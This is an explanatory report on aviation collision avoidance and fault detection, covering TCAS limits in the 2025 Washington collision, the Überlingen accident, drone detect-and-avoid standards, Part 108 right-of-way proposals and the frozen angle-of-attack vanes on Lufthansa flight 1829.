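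Caution is still reasonable, because a needless climb from 300 feet means abandoning a landing, and even a traffic advisory takes attention from the runway. NTSB investigators had two crews from flight 5342's airline fly the same approach in a simulator, gave them a traffic advisory at about the same point, and told them to look for traffic for five seconds. One captain found that the aeroplane had drifted high while he was looking and decided to go around. He said he had "very little spare capacity", even though the simulator did not reproduce the gusting wind of the accident night.

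Frequent false alarms also weaken the response to real ones. Washington's tower has a separate conflict alert for controllers, which was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision. According to research the NTSB cites, an estimated 81 to 87% of such alerts are nuisances. When the alert for the helicopter and the jet sounded, the controller took about six seconds to respond, partly because he was finishing an exchange with another helicopter.

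On a normal three-degree approach, an aircraft descends through 900 feet, the low-altitude limit for resolution advisories, about 2.8 nautical miles before touchdown. At 130 knots, it then flies for nearly 80 seconds without being able to receive an advisory, in airspace where traffic converges. Ground receivers recorded about 15 resolution advisories a month within ten nautical miles of Reagan National between April 2023 and March 2025, a count that excludes conflicts in which the aircraft was too low to receive one.

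### The Washington encounter with other equipment

TCAS worked as designed over the Potomac, where the jet was too low for a resolution advisory. The NTSB therefore looked at what other equipment, or TCAS with different limits, would have done.

It first reconstructed the alerts that an ADS-B In display on the jet would have given. The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out, but ground stations could relay its position from radar. One alert, "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", would have come 59 seconds before the collision, and another 35 seconds before. From either one, the pilots would have known where to look. TCAS announces only "Traffic, traffic", so a pilot has to find the symbol on the display before searching outside.

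MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the collision avoidance systems. For each set-up, it ran the encounter at least 100 times with different surveillance errors and counted near midair collisions, which it estimates to be about ten times as likely as actual collisions. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories but followed every resolution advisory, after five seconds for a first advisory and three for a follow-up.

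| Equipment | Result in the Washington encounter |
|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet, as flown | Traffic advisory at about 19 seconds, no resolution advisory |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, existing limits | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, no resolution advisory |
| TCAS II with advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of near midair collision over 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa with advisories down to 300 feet | Risk over 90% lower |
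| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS II on the jet unchanged | Risk over 50% lower |

ACAS Xa, the newer system, would have warned the jet's crew earlier but still given them no instruction, because it has the same low-altitude limits as TCAS. Those limits matter at least as much as how sophisticated the logic is. ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft version, would have helped by advising the helicopter crew instead. Its draft design stops alerting below 200 feet, and Lincoln Laboratory expected a significantly larger benefit if that limit were lowered to 100 feet.

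These percentages are based on a crew that always obeys, but this crew was hand-flying a turn close to the ground. The NTSB thinks the pilots probably would have manoeuvred, because the airline had trained them to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction. That seems reasonable, but one encounter is not enough to estimate how many needless go-arounds a 300-foot limit would cause at other airports, so the board asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits before requiring them.

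The reconstruction for ADS-B In shows when alerts would have sounded but does not estimate how much the risk would have fallen. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, has said the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had been equipped, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). She may well be right, given the 59 seconds' notice. Still, an ADS-B In display gives no avoidance instructions, and under FAA guidance, pilots should not use one to depart from a clearance. The crew would have had to find the helicopter, question the controller or abandon the approach on their own judgement.

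### When the controller and the advisory disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working two positions alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued resolution advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed theirs. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction, heard the controller repeat his instruction and kept descending. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

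The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed the same source of advice. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed below it, as the controller intended. If the Tupolev had climbed, it would have passed above the descending Boeing. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, and TCAS had no information about his instruction.

*AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty et al., 2025), a paper on testing warning systems, cites the accident to support the rule that a resolution advisory always takes precedence over a controller's clearance. ICAO made the rule explicit after the collision. A pilot who gets an advisory must follow it at once, even against the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the manoeuvre, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions that affect its path until the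 conflict is over. Stall, windshear and terrain warnings take priority over a resolution advisory, because TCAS makes little allowance for those hazards.

A fixed order of priority is valuable in itself, because two crews who cannot confer need to predict each other's behaviour. Putting TCAS first also makes sense because it updates about every second, whereas the radar data in the Washington case arrived every 4.7 seconds. TCAS also coordinates both aircraft directly, without a radio call that could be blocked or misheard.

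The accident also exposed a weakness in the software. TCAS could reverse an advisory when the other aircraft did not cooperate, but it did not do so in time when both were descending at nearly the same altitude. Version 7.1 added logic to handle this "vertical chase", which the Flight Safety Foundation explains can also arise when an aircraft without TCAS moves in a way that makes the advice ineffective. According to the FAA, the same version replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off" to make clear that the pilot should reduce the vertical rate. Both changes make the system more tolerant of human error, though a late reversal leaves pilots little time to act.

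### How well pilots comply, and whether the autopilot should do it

Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, compared recorded pilot responses with the response TCAS is designed for, which is to react within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Only 13% of pilots did this. Another 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

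Some of the pilots in these figures had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary, as often happens when aircraft pass close together under visual separation. They may have been right in most cases, so the figures don't mean that a quarter of advisories nearly ended in disaster. But a pilot who has identified the wrong aircraft feels just as certain, as the Potomac collision showed, and the other crew may be relying on a coordinated response.

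Delay matters most at low altitude, where the resolution advisory comes only 15 seconds before closest approach. Under the model's assumptions, an aircraft moves about 210 feet vertically in that time if the pilot reacts after five seconds, but less than 90 feet if the pilot takes ten. With an autopilot that starts after one second, it would move about 310 feet.

In 2009, Airbus introduced on the A380 an autopilot that flies resolution advisories. The crew can watch the manoeuvre and disconnect the autopilot at any time. If they are already flying by hand, the flight director, a set of guidance bars on the main display, shows them the manoeuvre to fly.

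In *Automated Collision Avoidance (ACA) and Automated Return to Course (ARTC)*, a NASA contractor's review concerned with uncrewed aircraft, Scheff (2018) defines automated collision avoidance as a reaction to the advisory without input from the pilot in command. In his sequence, the flight system receives the advisory, alerts the pilot, allows time to intervene "if appropriate", and sends commands to the flight controls. It then lets the pilot monitor the manoeuvre and reports when it has finished. Most of the dispute is over when intervention is appropriate, because every second set aside for it reduces the benefit of a fast response.

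The case for an automatic response is strong in an ordinary encounter at cruising altitude. The autopilot reacts promptly, moves in the advised direction and doesn't pull harder than necessary, so it is less likely to injure passengers who aren't strapped in. It also reliably flies its part of the manoeuvre coordinated between the two aircraft's systems, which the other aircraft's advice depends on. Meanwhile, the crew is free to watch the traffic and talk to the controller.

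But automation also removes the pilot's check on the advice. A pilot can disregard an advisory caused by faulty altitude data, or notice that following it would bring the aircraft close to a third one that has no transponder. A system that acts by itself therefore needs more reliable inputs than one that only advises. The requirements Scheff collected include independence between systems and reliability at least equal to a human crew's. The manufacturers he interviewed in 2018 complained that they couldn't find solid performance requirements to build to.

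Pilots would still need to practise flying advisories by hand, because a conflict can arise when the autopilot is off, as it did for flight 5342.

On balance, the compliance figures favour automatic response by default when the autopilot is already engaged, with the crew able to cancel it. They don't justify removing the crew's ability to cancel, which would require evidence that crews cancel correct advisories more often than they catch wrong ones. Counts of slow or opposite responses can't provide that evidence.

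### What US rules require in late 2026

Collision avoidance equipment became mandatory only after a long campaign. The NTSB made 116 recommendations on midair collisions between 1967 and 1987, eleven of them specifically about an onboard system. In 1986 an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The FAA issued a rule requiring the equipment in 1989. Turbine-powered airliners above 33,000 pounds must now carry TCAS II, while some smaller ones may use TCAS I, which gives only traffic advisories.

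Since 2020, most aircraft in busy US airspace have also had to broadcast their position with ADS-B Out, but no rule requires them to receive other aircraft's broadcasts with ADS-B In. In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA told the NTSB that the existing requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue more. After the accident, an FAA official testified that the agency now supported requiring ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is mandatory.

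Congress has taken longer to agree. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but in February 2026 the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House under a fast-track procedure (IANS, *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal*, 2026). The House passed a competing bill, the ALERT Act, in April. On 7 December 2026, committee leaders from both chambers announced a compromise, which Congress has not yet passed. They expect to attach it to a year-end package.

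*Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that aircraft already subject to the ADS-B Out rule would need ADS-B In by 31 December 2031. Larger aircraft would need equipment built into the cockpit, though IANS reports that some operators could get up to two more years to install it. Smaller aircraft could use cheaper portable receivers, but the crew would have to be able to hear the alerts, unlike those on the helicopter pilots' tablets.

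The compromise also narrows the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), routine and proficiency flights would no longer qualify. This would make ADS-B In more useful. However, the NTSB found that the helicopter's missing broadcast did not contribute to this collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet could not have received the broadcast.

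Some airlines have installed ADS-B In without waiting for a law to require it. American Airlines has fitted it to more than 300 Airbus A321s and found in trials with the FAA that it also made arrivals more efficient. In *US-Fluggesellschaften rüsten Flugzeuge mit Anti-Kollisionssystem nach* (2026), a German trade-press report, the head of the supplier Acron Technologies describes talks with most US airlines, though he has a commercial interest in suggesting strong demand. At the time of the accident, no certified ADS-B In product existed for some aircraft types, including the CRJ700 that flew as flight 5342.

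ACAS X has no comparable deadline. The NTSB wants it on new and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS, and wants ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports once RTCA has finished the standard. According to Walsh, the compromise directs the FAA only to develop a plan for advancing such systems. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones indefinitely. Most airliners could therefore have ADS-B In by the early 2030s and still get no resolution advisory during the last minute before landing.

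## What replaces the lookout when no pilot is on board?

When a drone flies beyond its operator's sight, sensors and software have to detect other aircraft in place of a pilot. Engineers call this combination detect and avoid (DAA). A DAA system keeps the drone well clear of other traffic, usually with gentle manoeuvres made early, and manoeuvres more sharply if a collision is imminent.

### Putting numbers on "well clear"

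The right-of-way rules don't put a figure on "well clear". RTCA supplied one for larger uncrewed aircraft in 2017, and NASA distributes reference software, called DAIDALUS, built around it. Two aircraft have lost well clear when all three of these conditions hold:

- On their present courses, they would pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- Their altitudes differ by 450 feet or less.
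- Modified tau, the time formula TCAS uses, has fallen to 35 seconds with a protection distance of 4,000 feet, or the aircraft are already within 4,000 feet horizontally.

If a drone and an aeroplane at the same altitude meet head-on, closing at 300 knots, they stop being well clear when they are 3.1 nautical miles apart, about 37 seconds before they would collide. If the drone is overtaking the aeroplane and closing at 40 knots, it can get as near as 0.9 nautical miles before they stop being well clear. An aircraft that will pass a mile to one side stays well clear at any speed.

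The system has to warn the remote pilot before that point. The standard has three levels of alert:

| Alert | What the pilot does | Time before well clear is lost | Distance in the head-on example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive: "Traffic, monitor" | Watches traffic that is nearby in altitude | 55 s | Not triggered |
| Corrective: "Traffic, avoid" | Agrees a manoeuvre with the controller | 55 s | 7.6 nautical miles |
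| Warning: "Traffic, maneuver now" | Manoeuvres, then tells the controller | 25 s | 5.1 nautical miles |

A sensor that supports the corrective alert in this example has to detect the other aeroplane 7.6 nautical miles away. The unwarned pilots in the 1986 trial typically saw the other aeroplane at about one mile. The distances differ mostly because the standard allows time for a remote pilot to talk to a controller and turn gently.

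These limits would cause constant alerts near an airport, where aircraft routinely fly closer together. Researchers have therefore tested a smaller volume there, with a horizontal limit of 1,500 feet and either a 15-second time limit or none.

### The risk ratio

Engineers measure how well a system prevents collisions by its risk ratio:

risk ratio = near midair collisions with the system ÷ near midair collisions without it

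Suppose a simulator runs 10,000 encounters, and 200 end in near midair collisions when nobody reacts. With the system switched on, 50 of those 200 still end that way, and the drone's own manoeuvres cause 10 new near midair collisions in encounters that would have been harmless. The risk ratio is 60 ÷ 200 = 0.30. A perfect system would score 0, and a system that scores above 1 causes more near midair collisions than it prevents.

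ASTM International, another standards body, set a maximum ratio of 0.30 for a drone that meets a crewed aircraft without ADS-B. How this compares with a human lookout depends on the estimate used. In the FAA-funded simulations of two Cessnas meeting head-on, the ratio was 0.78 with one pilot looking out and 0.58 with two. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) puts the ratio for two crewed aircraft between 0.004 and 0.24, so by that estimate the drone's limit is looser.

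The 2023 paper still concludes that drones meeting the standard would be at least as safe as crewed aircraft, because a small drone that enters the near-midair-collision volume is unlikely to hit the other aircraft. Its figures imply that about one in a thousand of these near misses would be a real collision, compared with one in forty for two crewed aircraft. That gives the drone a collision figure of about 0.0003, while the figures for crewed aircraft range from 0.0001 to 0.006. The drone is therefore safer across most of that range, but not when pilots perform at their best.

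The volume's dimensions of 500 by 100 feet rest on weak evidence. According to *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023), they come from about 4,500 near misses in 1968, for which pilots estimated the distances themselves. The volume greatly overstates the danger between two drones with one-metre wingspans, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed smaller volumes for them. Besides keeping the risk ratio low, a drone has to be able to do its job. If it turned away from every aircraft within ten miles, it would have an excellent risk ratio but might never complete a delivery.

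Flight tests alone can't establish the ratio, because measuring a value of 0.30 to within 0.05 would take more than 300 encounters, each on course for a near midair collision. Engineers use flights to check how sensors and aircraft behave, then simulate the encounters.

### From sensor to manoeuvre

Cooperative aircraft, which carry a transponder or broadcast their position by ADS-B Out, are the easiest to detect. A drone with an ADS-B receiver can pick up these broadcasts from far beyond camera range.

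Many low-flying aircraft don't broadcast their position. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters among those that may not have to. Detecting them requires radar, a camera or microphones. Radar measures distance directly and works at night, but it needs power and adds weight. RTCA's 2017 standard is written for aircraft with a high-power radar on board, which an aircraft the size of a Cessna can carry but a small delivery drone cannot. A small drone can use a radar on the ground, but only within that radar's coverage.

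Software then links successive detections into tracks and estimates each aircraft's velocity, because single measurements are too rough to act on. At five nautical miles, a one-degree error in bearing shifts the intruder's estimated position sideways by about 530 feet, which is more than the horizontal limit for a near midair collision. The software also has to recognise when radar and ADS-B have detected the same aircraft, or it will count one intruder as two.

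Software like DAIDALUS uses the tracks to work out which headings, speeds and altitudes would lead to a loss of well clear. The remote pilot or the drone then picks a safe one. Operators who want to fly beyond sight can use the FAA's voluntary form, *Detect and Avoid Equipment and Systems* (2025), to report who makes that choice, how long it takes from alert to manoeuvre, and what happens if the radio link fails. The form also covers the detection range with the classifier running, which matters because a sensor may pick up an object long before the software classifies it as an aircraft.

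### What a slow link does to the remote pilot

The traffic picture has to reach the remote pilot, and the pilot's command has to travel back to the aircraft. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) considers round-trip delays of 0.2 to 10 seconds. At a closing speed of 300 knots, two aircraft get 0.8 nautical miles closer in ten seconds, not counting the time the pilot needs to think. A turn that would have been safe when the pilot ordered it may therefore be too gentle by the time the aircraft receives the command.

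If the drone always acts by itself, the pilot has little say, even though they may know something the software doesn't. Tabassum and Bai calculated how long the drone can wait for the pilot before it has to act. They divided encounters into a grid by relative position, altitude, speed and heading, and solved a Markov decision process, the framework behind ACAS X. Waiting earns a small reward when the intruder is far away and a penalty as it gets close, while manoeuvring always scores zero. In most cells of the grid, the drone could wait 5 to 10 seconds. It had less time when the intruder approached head-on than when it came from behind.

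In flight, the drone waits for the pilot's command if the map allows at least four seconds and the software forecasts no loss of well clear. Otherwise the onboard system manoeuvres at once. The drone carries out a late command if it is still safe. If the pilot ordered a right turn that is no longer safe, the software looks first for a safe manoeuvre to the right, perhaps a harder turn, then for any safe turn, and then for a climb or descent.

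In simulations with varying delays, the number of times the software handed control to the onboard system fell by 88%, from 87,153 to 10,278. The drone received 16% more pilot commands, and no near midair collisions occurred. The lack of near midair collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because the 10,000 simulated encounters had random miss distances of up to 2,750 metres horizontally and 915 metres vertically. If the horizontal and vertical distances were drawn independently, only about 20 encounters would have become near midair collisions without any avoidance.

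The study is decent evidence that a drone can often wait for its remote pilot without much harm, but it doesn't show that the pilot's manoeuvres are better. The pilot in the study was also a model, which chose its manoeuvres using DAIDALUS. With a ten-second delay, some encounters leave no time for anyone else to act, so the onboard system still has to be safe enough to act alone.

### Detecting traffic with a camera

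A camera is light and cheap, and it needs nothing from the other aircraft. Its main limit is resolution. If a camera spreads 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, an aeroplane with a 10-metre wingspan covers about ten pixels at two nautical miles, and fewer than three at the 7.6 miles in the earlier example. A single camera also measures direction much better than distance, because a small aircraft nearby and a large one far away can look the same.

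*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) studies how to train a detector for this job. In the simulated system, a camera image goes to YOLOv5, a neural network that draws a box around each object it identifies as an aircraft and gives a confidence score. If the score is high enough, the drone interrogates the aircraft to get its altitude and speed. A controller loosely modelled on ACAS X then decides whether to climb or descend. The interrogation step assumes that the other aircraft has a working transponder, but cameras are most needed to find aircraft without one. The experiment therefore tests whether the network detects traffic, but not whether the system can measure how far away it is.

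A network trained in the ordinary way tries to reduce its average error, as if all misses were equally bad. Corso and colleagues instead calculated how much a miss adds to the collision risk in each situation s:

w(s) = Q(s, missed) − Q(s, detected)

Q is the expected cost of what follows, allowing for the chance that the network detects or misses the aircraft in later images. In an example with invented numbers, missing an intruder that is 60 seconds away raises the collision risk from 1% to 1.5%, because the camera will have many more chances to detect it, so w is 0.005. At 20 seconds, a miss raises the risk from 5% to 45%, and w is 0.40. At two seconds, the risk is 98% whether the network sees the intruder or not, and w is zero. Misses matter most when a converging aircraft is close but can still be avoided. A network that is right 99% of the time can be more dangerous than one that is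 right 95% of the time if its few mistakes all happen at that stage.

They used this in two ways. One was to add a penalty to the training loss L, where p is the network's confidence that an aircraft is present and λ sets the strength of the penalty:

L + λ × [p × Q(s, detected) + (1 − p) × Q(s, missed)]

Raising p by 0.1 lowers the bracketed expression by 0.1 × w(s), so training pushes the network hardest to detect aircraft in situations where detection helps most. The other approach was to generate more training images of situations with a high w.

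They tested the networks in 1,000 simulated encounters that would all have ended in near midair collisions without avoidance. The new loss function alone helped slightly. Choosing training images the new way, which requires no change to the network, cut near midair collisions by 33%, and combining the two cut them by 37%.

The encounters used straight flight paths and simulated images. The researchers defined a near midair collision as passing within 100 metres horizontally and 50 vertically, rather than using the usual limits. They also ignored false detections, which don't raise the collision risk in their model but in practice would make a drone dodge clouds and birds. They present the method as a way to train better detectors and don't claim that it guarantees safety.

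Small camera systems can have a short range. In flight tests by Carnegie Mellon University researchers in 2022, the AirTrack system tracked aircraft with a probability above 95% out to 700 metres. Two aircraft closing at 120 knots cover that distance in 11 seconds. That is enough time for a drone that reacts within a second and descends quickly, but usually not for a remote pilot on a slow link. Better neural networks can detect aircraft more reliably from a few pixels, but they can't detect one that leaves no usable trace in the image.

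Delivery drones already carry such equipment, but there is little public evidence about it. Amazon advertised its MK30 drone as having "a best-in-class perception system". AOPA, the main US association of private pilots, reports that two MK30s hit the same construction crane in Arizona in quick succession in October 2025. Amazon said it found no fault in the drones or their technology and added checks for moving obstructions such as cranes. If there was no fault, failing to detect a crane was within the system's normal performance. Hitting a crane is little evidence of how well the system detects other aircraft.

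### ACAS Xu and its neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, does both DAA jobs. It can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, which helps drones that climb slowly. Advising turns requires adding angles and speeds to the optimised table. An early research version of the table for turns took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics.

Stanford researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system picks the advice with the lowest score. The networks only approximate the table, so where two scores are nearly equal, a small error can change the advice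 from a left turn to a right one.

Testing can only sample the possible inputs, so in 2017 a Stanford team built a solver, Reluplex, to check whole regions of them. Each network contains 300 units that are either on, passing along a positive input, or off, outputting zero. Once you fix which units are on, the network is a linear formula, and a solver can determine exactly whether any input in the region breaks a stated rule. There are 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, far too many to try one by one, so Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to and rules out huge numbers of combinations together.

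One rule was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead, approaching, and within set limits of distance and speed. The solver proved that 42 of the networks follow this rule. It also found an input that made a network break another rule. Passing any number of tests would not have ruled out such an input.

These proofs cover only single pieces of advice. They don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, since that depends on how the aircraft turns, how late it starts and what the intruder does next. Even a series of sensible advisories can end in a collision. The proofs also assume the inputs are correct, so they don't cover a radar that puts the intruder in the wrong place. They apply to research networks rather than equipment in service.

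Flight tests address some of what the proofs leave out. Daleo's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X* describes flights that Reliable Robotics made for the FAA around Hollister Municipal Airport in California. Reliable combined a radar with ACAS Xu and used an automated Cessna Caravan, with a Cessna 182 as the intruder. The encounters included cooperative and non-cooperative traffic. The system's "behavior and output" changed between cruising flight and the airspace around the airport, where a single definition of well clear also causes problems. The FAA intends to use the data for certification standards for uncrewed aircraft above 55 pounds, which its small-drone rules don't cover.

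### Who gives way to a drone?

Under current US rules, small drones must yield to all other aircraft, and an operator needs a waiver or exemption to fly one beyond sight. The operator has to explain how the drone will avoid traffic. Most approved waivers rely on ADS-B, according to GAO, and people in the industry told GAO that it works better than cameras, microphones or radar.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond sight by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds. It would reverse the order of priority. As the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises it, a drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft was:

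- broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out or an approved alternative
- in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- over an area in the highest category of population density.

Drones would have to be able to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B or C airspace and over those densely populated areas. Elsewhere, if a delivery drone crossed the path of a crop duster flying low over a field without a transmitter, the drone wouldn't need a sensor that could detect the plane, and the crop duster's pilot would have to give way.

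Drone operators generally want crewed aircraft to broadcast. Ambrose reports in *Rulemaking Watch* that many support the proposed priority because it would reduce the need for expensive sensors on each drone. One trade group, the Small UAV Coalition, wants crewed aircraft below 500 feet to lose priority unless they broadcast. Another, the Commercial Drone Alliance, wants all crewed aircraft at those heights to be required to broadcast, with drones still yielding to those that do. The FAA considered such a requirement but left it out because of the cost.

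Pilots' groups think drones should be responsible for avoiding other aircraft. In its formal comments, AOPA (2025) argues that the more manoeuvrable aircraft should continue to give way, and that a drone able to stop and hover can get out of the way more easily than an aeroplane. More than 17,000 US aircraft have no electrical system to power a standard ADS-B transmitter. Balloonists and paraglider pilots add that they can't dodge a drone at short notice even if they know where it is.

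AOPA's best argument is that pilots can't see small drones. It cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that put the probability of detection well under 10% for the kind of drones hobbyists fly. The formula from the 1986 flight trial gives a similar figure, about a 7% chance of seeing a drone 12 seconds before impact if it has a visible area of two square feet and is closing at 120 knots in clear air. An ADS-B receiver in the cockpit wouldn't help much, because the FAA generally forbids small drones to transmit ADS-B Out.

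AOPA also says that ADS-B is unreliable at low altitude because terrain blocks signals between aircraft and ground stations. This point is weaker, because a drone with its own receiver can receive a nearby aircraft's signal directly. But transmitters sometimes fail, and a drone that relies only on their signals cannot detect an aircraft whose transmitter has failed.

Drone companies also disagree with each other. Amazon told the FAA that every Part 108 drone should be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, and cited its delivery flights, where birds and kites are also hazards. Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, opposes the requirement because of the added weight and complexity. Each company's position suits its own equipment, but Amazon's weakens the claim that the technology isn't feasible.

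Right of way determines who must move, but it prevents a collision only if that party knows the other is there. The proposal is weakest when neither party knows about the other. A transmitter in the crewed aircraft or a better sensor on the drone would fix this, but only the sensor would work for aircraft that can't carry a transmitter. Given the evidence about pilots' eyesight, it makes little sense to make the pilot responsible for giving way. The record so far is reassuring but short. NTSB officials told GAO that five of their 37 drone investigations since 2006 involved a midair collision with a crewed aircraft, but nearly all of that period predates large delivery fleets.

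The FAA reopened public comment on broadcasting and right of way for two weeks in early 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 10 July, and they still had it on 8 December, a day after Congress's deadline, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

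## How is a fault in the aircraft or its automation noticed?

A computer detects most faults on an airliner by comparing a reading with a fixed limit, another sensor or a calculated value, and then alerts the crew. This works well for single faults that the designers foresaw, but much less well when two sensors go wrong in the same way or when each reading looks plausible on its own but is inconsistent with the others.

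### Limits, comparisons and votes

The simplest check is a limit, such as a minimum oil pressure. Readings fluctuate, so engineers usually require a reading to stay beyond the limit for a short time before an alarm sounds. Suppose a healthy sensor gives ten readings a second, and noise pushes one in a hundred past the limit. An alarm triggered by single readings would go off falsely about every ten seconds. If it needed three bad readings in a row, and the noise in each was independent, it would go off falsely about once every 28 hours, but it would respond slightly later to a real fault.

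Checking a reading against a limit can't catch an error that is still plausible. Comparing it with a second sensor can reveal a disagreement, but not which sensor is wrong. With three sensors, the computer can reject the reading that disagrees with the other two (majority voting) or use the middle reading (mid-value selection). Using the middle reading keeps the result within the range of the two good sensors, even if the third is far off.

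An airliner's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. The wings stall if this angle gets too large. Small vanes on the fuselage measure it. The table compares the two methods, using invented readings and a voting rule that rejects any vane whose reading is more than 1.5 degrees from the average of all three.

| Case | Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Vane 3 | Average | Vane rejected | Middle reading |
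|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vane 3 is wrong | 2.0° | 2.2° | 5.1° | 3.1° | Vane 3 | 2.2° |
| Vanes 1 and 2 are frozen, true angle is 1.5° | 4.5° | 4.5° | 1.5° | 3.5° | Vane 3 | 4.5° |

Both methods succeed in the first case and fail in the second. When two readings agree, the third is twice as far from the average of all three as they are, so the voting rule rejects it first, even if it is the only correct one. Three sensors, like layers of protection against collision, help much less if one cause can disable two of them.

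### Lufthansa flight 1829

This happened to a Lufthansa Airbus A321 carrying 109 people on 5 November 2014, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators. Eight minutes after take-off from Bilbao, in air at −35°C, two of the three vanes froze. The flight recorder shows them stuck at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, and according to the manufacturer's analysis, the computers used a value of 4.5.

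The A321 has envelope protection that lowers the nose when the angle of attack gets too high. The angle that triggers it falls as the aircraft speeds up relative to the speed of sound, and on this flight it fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen angle-of-attack reading. The captain noticed the protection marking on his speed scale rising unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to gain speed, which is sensible when an aircraft is actually close to a stall, but here the extra speed lowered the limit further. He then disconnected the autopilot near 31,000 feet, and the protection became active at once.

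With the stick released, the computers lower the nose until the measured angle of attack drops to the limit. The frozen vanes couldn't register any drop, so the nose kept going down. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds he said the aircraft was barely responding, and the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. While the protection is active, pulling back commands a higher angle of attack. Once the commanded angle exceeded the frozen reading, the nose came up, and the aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet.

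About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the computers rejected the data from vane 3, the only one still working. This made the fault harder to find, but it didn't cause the descent, because the flight controls used only vanes 1 and 2 as long as both passed the comparison. The captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level, and the crew found no checklist that fitted. A maintenance message named vane 3, so they switched off its air data unit, saw no change and switched it back on.

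Technicians on the ground, who had all three readings from an automatic message, suggested at 8:52 that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. Fifty-five minutes after the descent began, at 8:59, the crew switched off the second vane's air data unit. The flight controls changed to alternate law, a mode with fewer protections, and the nose-down command stopped. The aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

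The aircraft already had the data needed to identify the frozen vanes. During the descent, its nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon. It was descending at 4,000 feet per minute, which at an estimated 430 knots for that height gives a path about 5 degrees below the horizontal. In still air, the difference between the two angles is the angle of attack, which was therefore just under 2 degrees, far from the vanes' reading of 4.5. Engineers call this kind of check analytical redundancy. Testing for a vane that stays still while speed and pitch change would also have worked, though the test would have to avoid false alarms in smooth air.

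Within five weeks, European regulators required a new emergency procedure telling crews to switch off two of the three air data units. A later US Department of Transportation rule required airlines to replace certain vanes and to inspect and heat-test others.

The protection can also fail to act when two vanes freeze. In 2008 an Airbus A320 on a test flight crashed near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered two vanes when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and the water froze at altitude. The vanes stuck at an angle normal for cruising flight, so when the crew slowed down to test the protection, it did not prevent a stall.

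### Telling the crew

US rules divide cockpit alerts into three levels. A warning, shown in red, requires the crew to notice and act immediately. A caution, shown in amber or yellow, requires them to notice immediately but lets them act later. An advisory gives them information that may call for action at some point. Warnings and cautions must reach the pilots through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing.

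Ranking alerts helps because pilots can deal with only one or two problems at a time. The A320 also holds back many less urgent alerts from 80 knots on the take-off run until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet. Otherwise, a pilot startled by a minor fault at high speed might abandon the take-off, which could be more dangerous than the fault.

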